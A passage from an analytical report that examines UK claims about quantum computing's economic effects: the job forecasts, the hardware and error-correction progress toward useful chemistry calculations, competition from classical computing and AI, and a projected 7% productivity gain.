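| Pessimistic | 25% | £1.7bn | about 13,300 | about 56,000 |

Only the optimistic scenario reaches 100,000 jobs by 2045. The middle scenario falls a little short and would reach that number around 2050. The pessimistic one would still be below 70,000 in 2055. To support 100,000 jobs by 2045, the industry would need a gross value added of about £3.05 billion, which means growing 55 to 60 per cent as much as mainframes did.

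Ministers took the estimate of 126,100 jobs from the most optimistic of three scenarios and rounded it down to 100,000. This made the claim look cautious, but 100,000 is still above the middle scenario's estimate. None of the March documents mentioned that the figure came from the most optimistic scenario.

### Gross and net jobs

All these figures are for gross jobs, which include every job linked to the industry, whatever the person would otherwise be doing. Net jobs exclude those that would have existed elsewhere. If an engineer leaves an aerospace company for a quantum start-up, the job at the start-up counts as a gross job, even though the number of people at work in the country stays the same.

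The Treasury tells officials to assume that the net figure is zero. Its manual for judging spending proposals, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), calls this the "principle of full displacement of jobs". Officials should assume that whoever fills a new job has left another one, not unemployment. They can depart from the rule only with "compelling evidence" and the approval of their chief economist or an equivalent. The usual argument for such a rule is that, over a period as long as twenty years, employment depends much more on how many people are able and willing to work than on which industries are hiring.

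The rule is for comparing ways to spend public money. Ministers can still quote a forecast of an industry's size, and HM Treasury accepts that effects on GDP and GVA can inform wider policy. The problem is describing the jobs as new or "created". The sector plan said quantum computing would "support" jobs, which is accurate for a footprint. *Secretary of State hails Sussex's quantum department for driving UK's economic growth* (Latchem, 2025), a University of Sussex article, cited the same plan as predicting that quantum computing would "create" 126,100 jobs. Kendall told Parliament about "100,000 new jobs". OQC's press release had already used "created", so the government did not introduce the mistake.

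An industry can be worth having even if it adds no net jobs. If 30,000 people moved from average jobs, producing £61,900 each a year, into quantum jobs producing £128,020, national output would rise by about £2 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, because people able to build quantum computers would seldom be in average jobs otherwise. Many would be designing chips or working on AI, and some might produce more there than in quantum. HM Treasury counts a move into more productive work as a gain. But it also tells officials to assume that government purchases from a particular industry do not in themselves raise national productivity, although new ideas from the work might.

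Multipliers make the problem worse, because they make a project look better when it uses more labour and materials. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall give the example of two ways to cut carbon emissions by the same amount, building a new green energy plant for £200 million or refitting an old one for £100 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the refit a net value of £149 million and the new plant £59 million. With a multiplier of 1.9 on the spending, the new plant ranks higher, at £162 million against £81 million, only because it costs twice as much. Likewise, if two companies built equally good quantum computers and one needed half as many workers and supplies, its footprint would be half as large.

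Input–output tables also contain no limits on supply. In the calculation, quantum companies can always hire another laser physicist without taking one from another employer, such as a hospital equipment maker. This is unrealistic because the industry's workers need years of specialist training.

Multipliers are useful for showing which suppliers depend on an industry and roughly how many people's jobs would be at risk if it failed or moved abroad. They can also describe a real increase in employment when workers and factories are idle, as in a recession. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall accept that public spending then has knock-on effects, but point out that the amount of spare capacity changes in ways that are hard to predict. Nobody knows how much there will be in 2045. Therefore, although the figure of 126,100 jobs is a reasonable way to express how big the industry might become, it is a bad guide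 to how many more people in the UK would have work.

### The forecast for Sussex

A region can gain jobs even when the country does not, because workers can move there from elsewhere. In February 2026 Oxford Economics applied its methods to Sussex and Greater Brighton. It forecast that the area's quantum computing industry would support 25,000 to 40,800 jobs across the UK by 2050, along with £2.5 billion to £4.1 billion of GVA. The South East would have 7,000 to 11,400 of the jobs, and purchases from suppliers and consumer spending would support the rest, nearly three-quarters, in other parts of the country.

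The Sussex jobs are presumably included in the national total, and would be a surprisingly large share of it. If the national number of jobs grows steadily between 2045 and 2055, it would reach about 137,000 in 2050 in the optimistic scenario and about 62,000 in the pessimistic one. Sussex would account for 30 per cent of the higher total and 40 per cent of the lower one, although Oxford, Cambridge, London and Bristol all have quantum companies or research groups.

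The Sussex forecast would also require very fast growth. The best-known quantum computing company in the area is Universal Quantum, which grew out of research at the University of Sussex. The Greater Brighton Economic Board estimated the company's contribution to the local economy at over £11.5 million, or £128,000 per worker, which implies about 90 staff. With a multiplier of 4.2, the forecast would require between 6,000 and 9,700 direct jobs.

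The Sussex figures come to about £100,000 of GVA per job, compared with £87,000 in the national forecast for 2045. Oxford Economics may have updated its prices or productivity figures, or the mix of jobs may be different. If the newer Sussex ratio applied to the whole country, the £11 billion of GVA forecast for 2045 would support about 110,000 jobs instead of 126,100.

Oxford Economics also made its Sussex forecast conditional on "sufficient funding", a condition the government left out when it quoted the national forecast. Without that funding, the effects on jobs and output could be around 40 per cent smaller, and the losses would probably grow over time. If the whole UK industry fell short by the same proportion, the optimistic total for 2045 would drop to about 76,000 jobs.

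## Whether quantum computers can do commercially useful work by 2035

The £212 billion projection assumes that industry will have found its first commercially valuable uses for quantum computers by 2035. Engineers must build a machine that can complete a long calculation without an uncorrected error, and someone must find a calculation that is worth more than it costs to run and that ordinary computers cannot do more cheaply.

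### The UK's official goal for 2035

The UK government's *National Quantum Strategy Missions* (2023) sets a target of having "accessible, UK-based quantum computers capable of running 1 trillion operations" by 2035. These are meant to support applications with "benefits well in excess of classical supercomputers across key sectors of the economy". A footnote defines the trillion as the number of operations a machine can perform before a single logical error, which is one that gets past error correction. The fastest machines of 2023 managed a few hundred error-free operations, according to the same footnote.

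Rishi Sunak's government set this goal, and the next government funded it in June 2025, according to techUK's *Ambitious quantum computing mission officially funded as part of the Industrial Strategy*. The interim milestones have since slipped. The 2023 plan aimed for a million operations by 2028 and a billion by 2032. The NQCC moved these to 2030 and 2033 in *The UK has thrown down the gauntlet on quantum*, published days after the March 2026 announcement, but kept the target of a trillion operations by 2035. That leaves two years instead of three for the last thousandfold improvement. The NQCC also wrote that the government's £1 billion is for machines capable of a billion operations by 2031, two years before the NQCC's own milestone for the best machines anywhere.

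For its £212 billion projection, Oxford Economics assumed only a first valuable use of quantum computers, which the UK could achieve even if it misses its target of a trillion operations. The 2023 plan expected a million operations to be enough to start exploring chemical simulations that might improve catalysts, and a billion to be enough to speed up drug discovery.

### When error correction starts to help

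Encoding a logical qubit in more physical qubits makes it more reliable only if the physical qubits' failure rate is below a certain level, called the threshold. Each extra qubit can also fail, so above the threshold, adding qubits introduces errors faster than the code removes them.

Physicists measure the size of a code by its distance, d. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, a distance-5 code any two, and a distance-7 code any three. When the physical error rate, p, is below the threshold, p*, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p ÷ p*)^((d+1)/2). If p is a tenth of p*, raising d by two makes logical errors ten times rarer.

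*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of error correction on Helios, a 98-qubit computer built by the researchers' employer, Quantinuum. Each qubit is a single charged atom held in an electric field. The researchers stored logical qubits in error-correcting codes of three sizes and counted how often the logical qubits had errors.

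| Code distance | Physical qubits for one logical qubit | Logical errors per million rounds of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

Errors fell about 12-fold with each step, so Helios is well below the threshold. The figure for distance 7 comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be from 3 to 9 in a million.

Storing a qubit is also easier than computing with it. When Lavasani and colleagues ran operations on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, about 70 in a million failed. They could not try distance 7, because two such qubits would not fit on the machine. They also used only a restricted set of operations, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful program also needs harder operations, such as the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. A fault-tolerant machine has to prepare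 special states for each of these gates, which takes many more qubits.

The results still give a rough idea of how many qubits the UK's milestones would need. If errors kept falling 12-fold with each step, and one operation took one round of checks, a million error-free operations would need a code of distance 9, or about 120 physical qubits for each logical one. A billion would need about 340 and a trillion about 660. Nobody has run codes that large on Helios, and new kinds of error might appear in bigger machines. But the best hardware already meets the first requirement, a low enough error rate, and mainly lacks qubits.

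### A worked example from chemistry

Researchers often estimate how large a quantum computer needs to be by using the simulation of FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms, as a benchmark. FeMoco is part of nitrogenase, the enzyme that microbes use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories need high heat and pressure to make ammonia for fertiliser, so a catalyst that worked more like the enzyme could be very valuable. The standard task is to calculate the lowest energy of the cluster's electrons to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, known as chemical accuracy. Researchers use two standard models of the cluster, one with 54 orbitals (the states that electrons can occupy) and a more complete one with 76.

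The best-known method for the larger model uses 1,459 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) calculates the hardware this would need, assuming that one operation in a thousand fails and a round of error checks takes a millionth of a second. Those figures are reasonable for a good superconducting computer, the type that Google, IBM and OQC build.

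The logical qubits need working space around them, which raises the number of places by 50 per cent, to 2,189. At distance 27, each place takes 2 × 28², or 1,568, physical qubits, or 3.4 million in all. Four "factories" that prepare the special states for Toffoli gates bring the total to 4.37 million. Together the factories supply one gate every 31 microseconds, so a billion gates take about 8.7 hours. There is about an 8 per cent chance that an error spoils the run and the operators have to start again.

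These estimates have fallen quickly. An early method for the 54-orbital model needed about 10¹⁵ T gates, another resource-intensive operation, according to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025). Later methods cut this by a factor of about three million, to 340 million, but increased the number of logical qubits from 111 to 1,137.

The number of physical qubits needed has fallen too. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes a way to pack idle logical qubits into "cold storage", which is compact but slow to access. A machine with 89,000 physical qubits could then handle the 54-orbital model in under a month. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026), from the French company Alice & Bob, reduces the number to 6,808. Its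 "cat qubits" suppress one of the two main kinds of error in the hardware itself, leaving much less for the code to correct.

Machines that use charged atoms make fewer errors but run far more slowly, and each round of error checks may take 100 times as long. *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2025) describes how a calculation that would have taken such a machine 22 years could be done in a day with 1.8 million qubits. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) that a calculation for the larger FeMoco model would take a little over a day on a machine of this type.

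| Estimate | Type of qubit | FeMoco model | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* | Superconducting | 76 orbitals | 4.37 million | 8.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues, smallest machine | Superconducting | 54 orbitals | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, medium machine | Superconducting | 54 orbitals | 200,000 | under a day |
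| Low and colleagues, large machine | Superconducting | 54 orbitals | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | Cat | 54 orbitals | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Koh and colleagues | Charged atoms | 76 orbitals | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 33 hours |

The lowest estimates depend on the most optimistic assumptions. Low and colleagues tested their codes only up to distance 18, but the calculation needs distances of 20 to 27. They worked out most of the design by hand and do not expect the results to be exact. Kroell and colleagues assume that the suppressed kind of error happens about once in 10¹⁶ opportunities. If it happened once in 10¹¹ instead, the machine would need about 12,000 qubits.

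This calculation alone would not produce a better catalyst. To understand how nitrogenase works, chemists need to know how the energy changes as nitrogen binds to the cluster and reacts, which takes many calculations, some on larger models. A company might run hundreds before it learned anything useful. That is impractical at a month each, so a commercial machine would probably need to be nearer the top of the range than the bottom.

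### Where the hardware stood in late 2026

*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measures the largest program that each of four leading machines could run before errors swamped the result. It counts program size in standard operations and uses the same units for the programs needed to simulate FeMoco and to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption.

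| Machine or task | Size of program, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's ibm_boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Google's Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| Quantinuum's H2-1 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |
| FeMoco (76 orbitals) in five days | 340 million | 800 |

Several of the authors work for Quantinuum, whose machines performed best, but Google's staff ran the tests on Willow. The differences between the machines are also tiny compared with how far all of them are from doing a useful task. Helios would have to run programs about 200,000 times as long. Speed is a much smaller problem. The American machines from Google and IBM are already fast enough for both tasks, and Helios would need to be at most 20 times faster.

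At their recent pace of improvement, quantum computers would become useful somewhere between 2050 and 2070. Quantinuum's scores have doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's about every 2.1. To reach the FeMoco target by the end of 2035, the best score would have to double every six months.

However, that trend comes from machines without error correction, and there are good reasons to expect it not to continue. A computer whose qubits fail once in a thousand operations can't run programs much longer than 500 operations, however many qubits it has. Error correction removes that limit. Proctor and colleagues calculated that an error-corrected machine with up to 10,000 very good qubits could run programs of about 2 million operations. That is over a thousand times more than Helios can run, but less than a hundredth of what simulating FeMoco would require.

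So far, error correction has lowered scores on this test. Helios scored 1,504 without encoding and 40 with up to eight logical qubits, using a simple code that Proctor and colleagues had not chosen for performance. An error-corrected machine outscoring every uncorrected one on this test would be a better sign of progress than any count of logical qubits.

Counts of logical qubits can mislead because companies use the term for codes of very different strength. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) pointed out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that it used a code of distance 2, which can detect an error but not correct it. When such a code finds an error, operators usually have to discard the run, and almost every run of a long program would contain one. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones,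 to run an optimisation method. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), they did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports the largest number of error-corrected logical qubits, 70, used for a task that would have taken supercomputers years. This alone would not count as commercial viability, because a task can be very hard for a supercomputer without being worth money to anyone.

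The companies plan to progress much faster than the trend. IBM announced in June 2025 that it would build a machine with 200 logical qubits, capable of 100 million operations, by 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits, capable of a billion, by 2033. Quantinuum plans a fully fault-tolerant computer in 2029. IonQ aims for two million physical qubits by 2030, and OQC for 200 logical qubits in 2028 and 50,000 in 2034. Google's roadmap ends with a machine of a million physical qubits but gives no date.

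If IBM keeps to its schedule, its 2033 machine would be roughly big enough for the larger FeMoco model, leaving only two years for delays before the deadline in the Oxford Economics scenario. The machine would also be able to run only a thousandth of the UK's goal of a trillion operations. Investors and governments provide funding based partly on these plans, which is a reason to treat the dates as ambitions. Proctor and colleagues warn that the high cost of development creates strong incentives for hype.

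A useful chemistry machine by 2035 is therefore possible but far from assured. Two trends support the possibility independently of roadmaps: error rates have fallen below the threshold, and better methods keep reducing the size of the machine needed for FeMoco. But the biggest computers in the benchmark have between 98 and 156 qubits, and most designs for FeMoco need at least 89,000.

### Competition from ordinary computers and AI

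Ordinary computers have been improving at the same chemistry. FeMoco became the standard example because its many unpaired electrons seemed to make it too hard for them to simulate. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated its energy without a quantum computer, using the same 76-orbital model (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*).

The problem is hard because the electrons can settle into a huge number of competing arrangements, but each arrangement is fairly simple to describe. Zhai and colleagues recognised this and succeeded by generating 78,750 starting points, ranking them with methods that need little computation, and applying two more demanding methods to the few that ranked best. These two methods gave nearly the same energy, with a cautiously estimated uncertainty of about 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

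That answer relied on extrapolation, which has no formal guarantee of accuracy. The calculations took about 2.8 million hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $115,000 at ordinary cloud prices. Without extrapolation, they would need about 4 billion hours and cost nearly $170 million. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, if one existed, could still be the cheapest way to get a more rigorous answer. But Kroell and colleagues now describe FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs, not as proof that quantum computers would beat ordinary ones.

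Koh and colleagues calculated the hourly price at which solving each of seven chemistry problems on a quantum computer would cost the same as on an ordinary one. If the ordinary calculation costs $1,000 and the quantum one takes ten hours, for example, the break-even price is $100 an hour. They compared the results with $7,000 an hour, the rate for reserving one of IonQ's 36-qubit machines through Amazon. This comparison favours quantum computing, because the calculations need machines with millions of qubits.

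Ordinary computers were still cheaper for six of the seven problems. The highest break-even price among those six was $1,388 an hour, and for one ruthenium catalyst it was 11 cents. For FeMoco it was between $721 and $12,114, depending on how the ordinary calculation was extrapolated, so either type of computer could be cheaper. The comparison favours ordinary computers, because a quantum computer has to beat every classical method.

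This does not rule out a market in chemistry. Some answers would be worth more than the price of the computer, such as those in a search for a drug during a pandemic. Koh and colleagues suggest looking at other problems, such as how electrons move over time. They also found that ordinary methods can fail without warning. For one group of enzyme calculations, published energies that seemed to have converged on the right answer were off by up to 20 times the precision chemists want. A quantum computer would be a valuable independent check on results like these.

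AI adds to the competition that quantum computers face. Koh and colleagues cite a FeMoco calculation that combined another classical method with QiankunNet, a neural network for predicting how electrons behave, and took 1.75 hours on 1,280 nodes of a supercomputer. Zhai and colleagues expect that accurate results from ordinary computers could train machine-learning models to simulate whole reactions. If so, a drug or chemical company might get predictions good enough for its purposes before a suitable quantum computer is on sale.

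AI can also help quantum computers. The ordinary computer that interprets the error checks has to keep up with them, or the calculation stalls. The most accurate program that Lavasani and colleagues used was generally too slow for this. They also trained two neural networks on simulated errors, and both could process a round in a few hundred millionths of a second, about ten times faster than Helios produces the data. The networks were somewhat less accurate, with errors falling seven- or eightfold with each increase in code size, compared with 12-fold for the slower program, and the team did all the decoding after the experiment. Faster decoding is useful, but it doesn't provide the additional qubits that quantum computers need. Better chemistry methods for ordinary computers, by contrast, directly reduce the number of problems left for quantum computers to solve.

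### Which industries have suitable problems

The largest expected speedups are in simulating molecules and materials and in breaking encryption. Breaking RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million Toffoli gates, close to the requirements for simulating FeMoco. Breaking encryption would be valuable to intelligence agencies and criminals, but it would not make the economy more productive, and everyone else would have to pay for new security.

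For much of optimisation and search, the proven quantum speedup is only quadratic, as with Grover's algorithm. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) argues that speedups of this size will rarely be useful in practice, because each quantum step is so slow that it cancels out the gain on all but enormous problems.

Suppose the machine in the FeMoco example needs 1,000 Toffoli gates, or about 31 milliseconds, to test one possible answer. An ordinary chip with thousands of processing units might test one every billionth of a second. With Grover's method, the quantum computer would be faster only on problems that took it more than about two weeks. Against 1,000 such chips, the break-even point would rise to about 38 years. With a quartic speedup, where the number of steps grows with the fourth root of the problem's size, break-even would come after about ten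 seconds against one chip and two minutes against 1,000. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer therefore recommended looking for speedups that are at least cubic or quartic. They also advised against problems with large amounts of data, which quantum computers would read very slowly.

Researchers have since looked for larger gains in optimisation. In 2025 Stephen Jordan and colleagues published a method, decoded quantum interferometry, that appears to give a much greater than quadratic speedup on a problem of fitting a polynomial to data. That problem has a lot of mathematical structure, and it is unclear whether many problems in planning delivery routes or choosing investment portfolios have anything similar. The method that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran on 12 logical qubits is a rule of thumb with no proven advantage on real business problems. It might work better in practice than anyone can prove,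 as many ordinary optimisation programs do, but testing that will require larger quantum computers.

These differences do not match the gains that Oxford Economics projected for each industry. Molecular simulation could plausibly matter in pharmaceuticals, which would gain 54 per cent, and in electrical manufacturing, where it could help with batteries and new materials. But the chemical industry, whose problems are probably the best fit for quantum computers, would gain only 26 per cent. Business services would gain 32 per cent, transport 26 per cent and financial services 24 per cent. Quantum computers would mostly help those three with scheduling, routing, pricing and risk, for which the proven speedups are usually quadratic at best.

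This matters more for the £212 billion than the exact year of the first useful machine, because most of the projected national gain would come from business and financial services. A quantum computer that designed a profitable catalyst in 2035 would meet Oxford Economics' definition of commercial viability, but it would not make banks, insurers and consultancies a quarter or a third more productive. They would still need a quantum method that beats their existing software.

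## Whether useful quantum computers would raise UK productivity by 7%

Oxford Economics expects the UK to be up to 1 per cent more productive in 2035 than it would be without quantum computers, and up to 7 per cent more productive by 2045, if engineers build a useful quantum computer by 2035 and programmers find methods that help banks and consultancies as well as chemists. To raise the gain from 1 to 7 per cent over those ten years, quantum computers would have to add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, since (1.07 ÷ 1.01)^(1/10) is about 1.006.

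### What an extra 0.6 points a year would mean

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts of the UK economy, expects trend growth in output per hour to slow to 0.7 per cent in 2027 and then rise to 1.1 per cent in 2031 (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, October 2026). Output per worker, the measure Oxford Economics used, would grow more slowly, at about 0.9 per cent, because the OBR expects the average working week to keep shortening. If that rate lasted until 2035, quantum computers would have to raise it by about two-thirds, to 1.5 per cent.

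Productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year would be quite ordinary, but a single technology would have to provide 0.6 percentage points of it, which would be difficult. Output per worker has grown by 1.6 per cent a year since Labour won the 2024 election, up from 0.3 per cent in the previous decade, according to Van Reenen's *Budget 2026* (2026). Before about 2005, the trend in output per hour was 2.1 per cent a year, according to calculations from official data in the Soft Machines blog post *Why productivity growth is important* (2025).

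The OBR's central forecast is that AI will add 0.2 points a year by the medium term. It has said AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The higher figure is the fairer comparison, because Oxford Economics' 7 per cent is also an upper limit. Even so, to reach 7 per cent, quantum computing would have to add three-quarters as much to growth as the OBR thinks AI might at best. AI can help with writing, programming, customer service and most other office work, whereas the known quantum methods help only with certain calculations.

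Economists have made similar estimates for older technologies. Nicholas Crafts studied steam power in Britain, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industrial robots, and Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel studied American firms' use of computers, software and communications equipment.

| Technology | Place and period | Percentage points added to productivity growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.4 |
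| Industrial robots | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | 0.4 |
| Computers, software and communications | US, 1991–1995 | 0.5 |
| Computers, software and communications | US, 1996–1999 | 1.0 |
| Quantum computers (projected) | UK, 2035–2045 | 0.6 |

Quantum computing would therefore have to add more to productivity growth than steam did at its peak, and more than half as much as computers did during the late-1990s boom. Steam's contribution peaked about 80 years after James Watt's improved engine went on sale, and that of computers about 45 years after the first commercial models. Oxford Economics expects quantum computers to raise annual productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points as soon as they become useful.

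Even afterwards, it would be hard to check whether quantum computers had raised UK productivity by 7%. Productivity growth picked up after 2024 in IT and professional services, which use a lot of AI, but also in hotels, restaurants and shops, which the OBR thinks AI has affected less, so it is unclear how much of the rise AI caused. The amount of past growth is also uncertain. In September 2026 the ONS raised its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent a year, largely because its old method had missed some of the holiday that people take. Over those 14 years, the revision is as large as the effect projected for quantum computing.

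Forecasters also have a poor record of predicting productivity. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic, although the revised ONS data make some of them look better. Those forecasts covered about five years, while Oxford Economics was forecasting twenty years ahead.

### Why the gains usually come late

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the example of electric motors to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. When factories first bought electric motors, in the late nineteenth century, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor, so the machines still had to stand along the shafts and belts that carried its power. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit the work.

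Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because many industries can use them and each has to work out how. The costs come before the benefits. Suppose a company has 100 staff and a GVA of £10 million a year, or £100,000 per worker. If it moves five people off their usual work to learn what a quantum computer could do for it, its GVA falls to about £9.5 million and its productivity falls by 5 per cent. This may be an excellent investment, but official statistics mostly treat training and reorganisation as running costs, so at first they show only the fall in output.

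Whether quantum computing belongs in this group is debatable, because it speeds up so few kinds of calculation. If it doesn't, fewer firms would have to reorganise, but a 7 per cent gain across the economy would be much harder to achieve.

Forecasters usually assume that adoption follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt the technology. The Boston Consulting Group's *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* estimates the gain from AI at full adoption and multiplies it by the share of full adoption that firms have reached each year. Oxford Economics' figures follow a similar curve, but with 12 per cent of the final gain already in place in 2035.

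That is a surprisingly high figure for the first year of valuable use. A machine that took 8.7 hours per calculation, like the one in the FeMoco example, could run about 1,000 a year. If there were only one such machine, each calculation would have to be worth £23 million to British firms to add £23 billion to GDP that year. With 100 machines, each would have to be worth £230,000. A calculation that led to a much better catalyst could be worth far more than that, but most calculations in a research project lead to nothing useful.

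The case for quantum computers is strongest in chemistry, but discoveries there are slow to bring economic benefits. A new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients because it must go through laboratory studies and several rounds of clinical trials. If a quantum computer helped to find a drug in 2036, the drug might not be on sale by 2045, although the company could save money on laboratory work sooner. Better delivery routes or investment portfolios could bring benefits within weeks, but nobody has shown that quantum computers have a large advantage on those problems. To raise productivity by 7 per cent by 2045, quantum computers would need uses that are both very valuable and quick to bring benefits, and there is no clear example yet.

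### The argument that growth could slow first

Chander Velu, a professor of innovation and economics at Cambridge University, and Fathiro Putra, a lecturer at the Bandung Institute of Technology in Indonesia, argued in *Nature* that quantum computers could initially slow productivity growth. Information Age's *Why quantum computing could hit your business short-term* quotes them as saying that digital computers had also slowed it, by 0.76 percentage points a year for 15 years. Growth then rose sharply in the 1990s, once many industries had adjusted.

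A slowdown of that size from 2035 would leave UK productivity about 7 per cent lower in 2045 than it would have been without quantum computers, instead of 7 per cent higher. This is unlikely. The slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s had other causes too, including two oil crises, and computers were then a small part of most firms' equipment. Quantum computers would have to take up a lot of the country's staff and investment to slow productivity growth that much. A small dip among the firms that try them first is more plausible, but even that is hard to reconcile with a 1 per cent gain for the whole economy in the first year.

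Velu's *A Quantum Leap in Productivity* explains why the dip in productivity could be worse than the one for digital computers. Firms may start with problems they already solve in other ways, so the improvement would be small and the cost of fitting quantum computers into existing systems would be high. Most managers and engineers know no quantum mechanics, which makes it hard for them to see what the machines are good for. Quantum computers could also break the encryption firms rely on, forcing them to pay for new security.

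Velu and Putra mostly propose ways to help firms find uses for quantum computers. They want governments to encourage private investment through missions with large goals, such as better weather forecasting or a more resilient financial system. Once a project had shown that a use worked, researchers would set out what firms needed to change, including their business models and how they work with suppliers. They also propose a common language for quantum software, similar to the Unified Modelling Language, a standard set of diagrams that programmers use to plan ordinary software. Managers, engineers and physicists could then discuss the same program without all knowing the physics.

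They suggest new mathematical methods of encryption for security and, eventually, a network of quantum computers with secure links. Velu gives the example of two companies sharing spare time on their 3D printers. A technique called blind quantum computing could let them exchange the data without either learning how the other's factory operates.

The missions and the common language would tackle the delay directly. A quantum network is a less convincing way to avoid a slow start, because it still has to be developed. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre told UK organisations to finish moving to new encryption by 2035, so much of the cost should come before then and wouldn't slow growth afterwards.

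### What could make adoption faster

Cloud access is the best reason to expect quantum computers to spread faster than earlier technologies. A drug company could rent one by the hour, without buying the machine or hiring people to maintain it, and could stop if the results were disappointing. When the supplier improved the machine, every customer would benefit at once. Software companies could also add quantum calculations to the chemistry programs that researchers already use, so a chemist would notice only a more accurate answer. Adoption might not have to reach many firms, because a few large companies do much of the research in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

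However, easy access doesn't guarantee quick adoption. Anyone with a web browser can use AI in plain English, often for free, but only 30 per cent of UK businesses reported using at least one type of AI in September 2026, according to an ONS survey cited by the OBR. That share had doubled in two years, but most businesses still weren't using AI almost four years after ChatGPT came out.

British firms' spending on ordinary software also grew at half the US rate between 2017–19 and 2021–23, according to *Growth Mais-day* (Hale, 2026), a response by the Resolution Foundation think tank to Reeves's lecture. Firms will also need staff who can recognise a problem that suits a quantum computer. The UK Quantum Skills Taskforce (2025) called the skills to "develop and adopt" quantum technologies critical to future growth.

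### How other forecasts compare

The Government Office for Science commissioned a study with a far lower estimate for quantum, PwC's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* (2025). The study is the source of the 8.4 per cent gain that the sector plan attributed to emerging technologies. Only 0.08 points of that gain come from quantum technology (with a range from 0.03 to 0.11), or about £2 billion a year by 2035, compared with 2.98 points from AI. Oxford Economics expects a gain of 1 per cent for the same year, more than ten times as much, even though it counted only quantum computing and PwC also included sensors.

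PwC's estimate is probably too low. It depends on a 2023 survey that asked 504 businesses how much they planned to invest, and few firms budget for a machine that doesn't exist yet. PwC also left out the benefits of better products, which could be very important in drugs and materials. The study stops at 2035, so it can't rule out a 7 per cent gain ten years later. But it suggests that British firms were not preparing for a gain of 1 per cent in 2035.

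Two widely quoted forecasts cover the whole world. BCG expects quantum computing to create $450 billion to $850 billion of economic value by 2040, and a market of $90 billion to $170 billion for suppliers, according to Marks & Clerk's *Quantum Computing To Create Over $450 Billion Of Economic Value By 2040* (2024). McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) puts the "value at stake" at $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion by 2035. The table's last column converts the world totals to a rough British share, assuming the UK produces 3.4 per cent of world output and a pound is worth $1.30.

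| Forecast | What it measures | Year | Published amount | UK amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | UK GDP from all quantum technology | 2035 | 0.08% | about £2bn |
| Oxford Economics | UK GDP from quantum computing | 2035 | up to 1% | £23bn |
| McKinsey | World "value at stake" | 2035 | $1.3–2.7tn | £34–71bn |
| BCG | World economic value from quantum computing | 2040 | $450–850bn | £12–22bn |
| Oxford Economics | UK GDP from quantum computing | 2040 | up to 4% | £98bn |

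Oxford Economics' estimate for 2040 is four to eight times the UK's proportionate share of BCG's global estimate. For both to be right, the UK would have to receive 15 to 28 per cent of the world's gains. It might receive more than its size suggests, because its finance and pharmaceutical industries are large, but hardly that much more.

McKinsey's range is higher than Oxford Economics' estimate for 2035, but "value at stake" sounds like what industries could gain if everything went well rather than a forecast of GDP. For comparison, McKinsey puts quantum computing companies' 2025 revenue at just over $1 billion. The estimates for 2035 differ so widely, from about £2 billion to £71 billion, that none is good evidence for another.

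BCG and Oxford Economics also seem to disagree about how users and suppliers would split the gains. In BCG's forecast, the total value is five times the suppliers' revenue. Oxford Economics' £212 billion is about 56 times the £3.8 billion that the UK's quantum computing industry would contribute in the most optimistic scenario.

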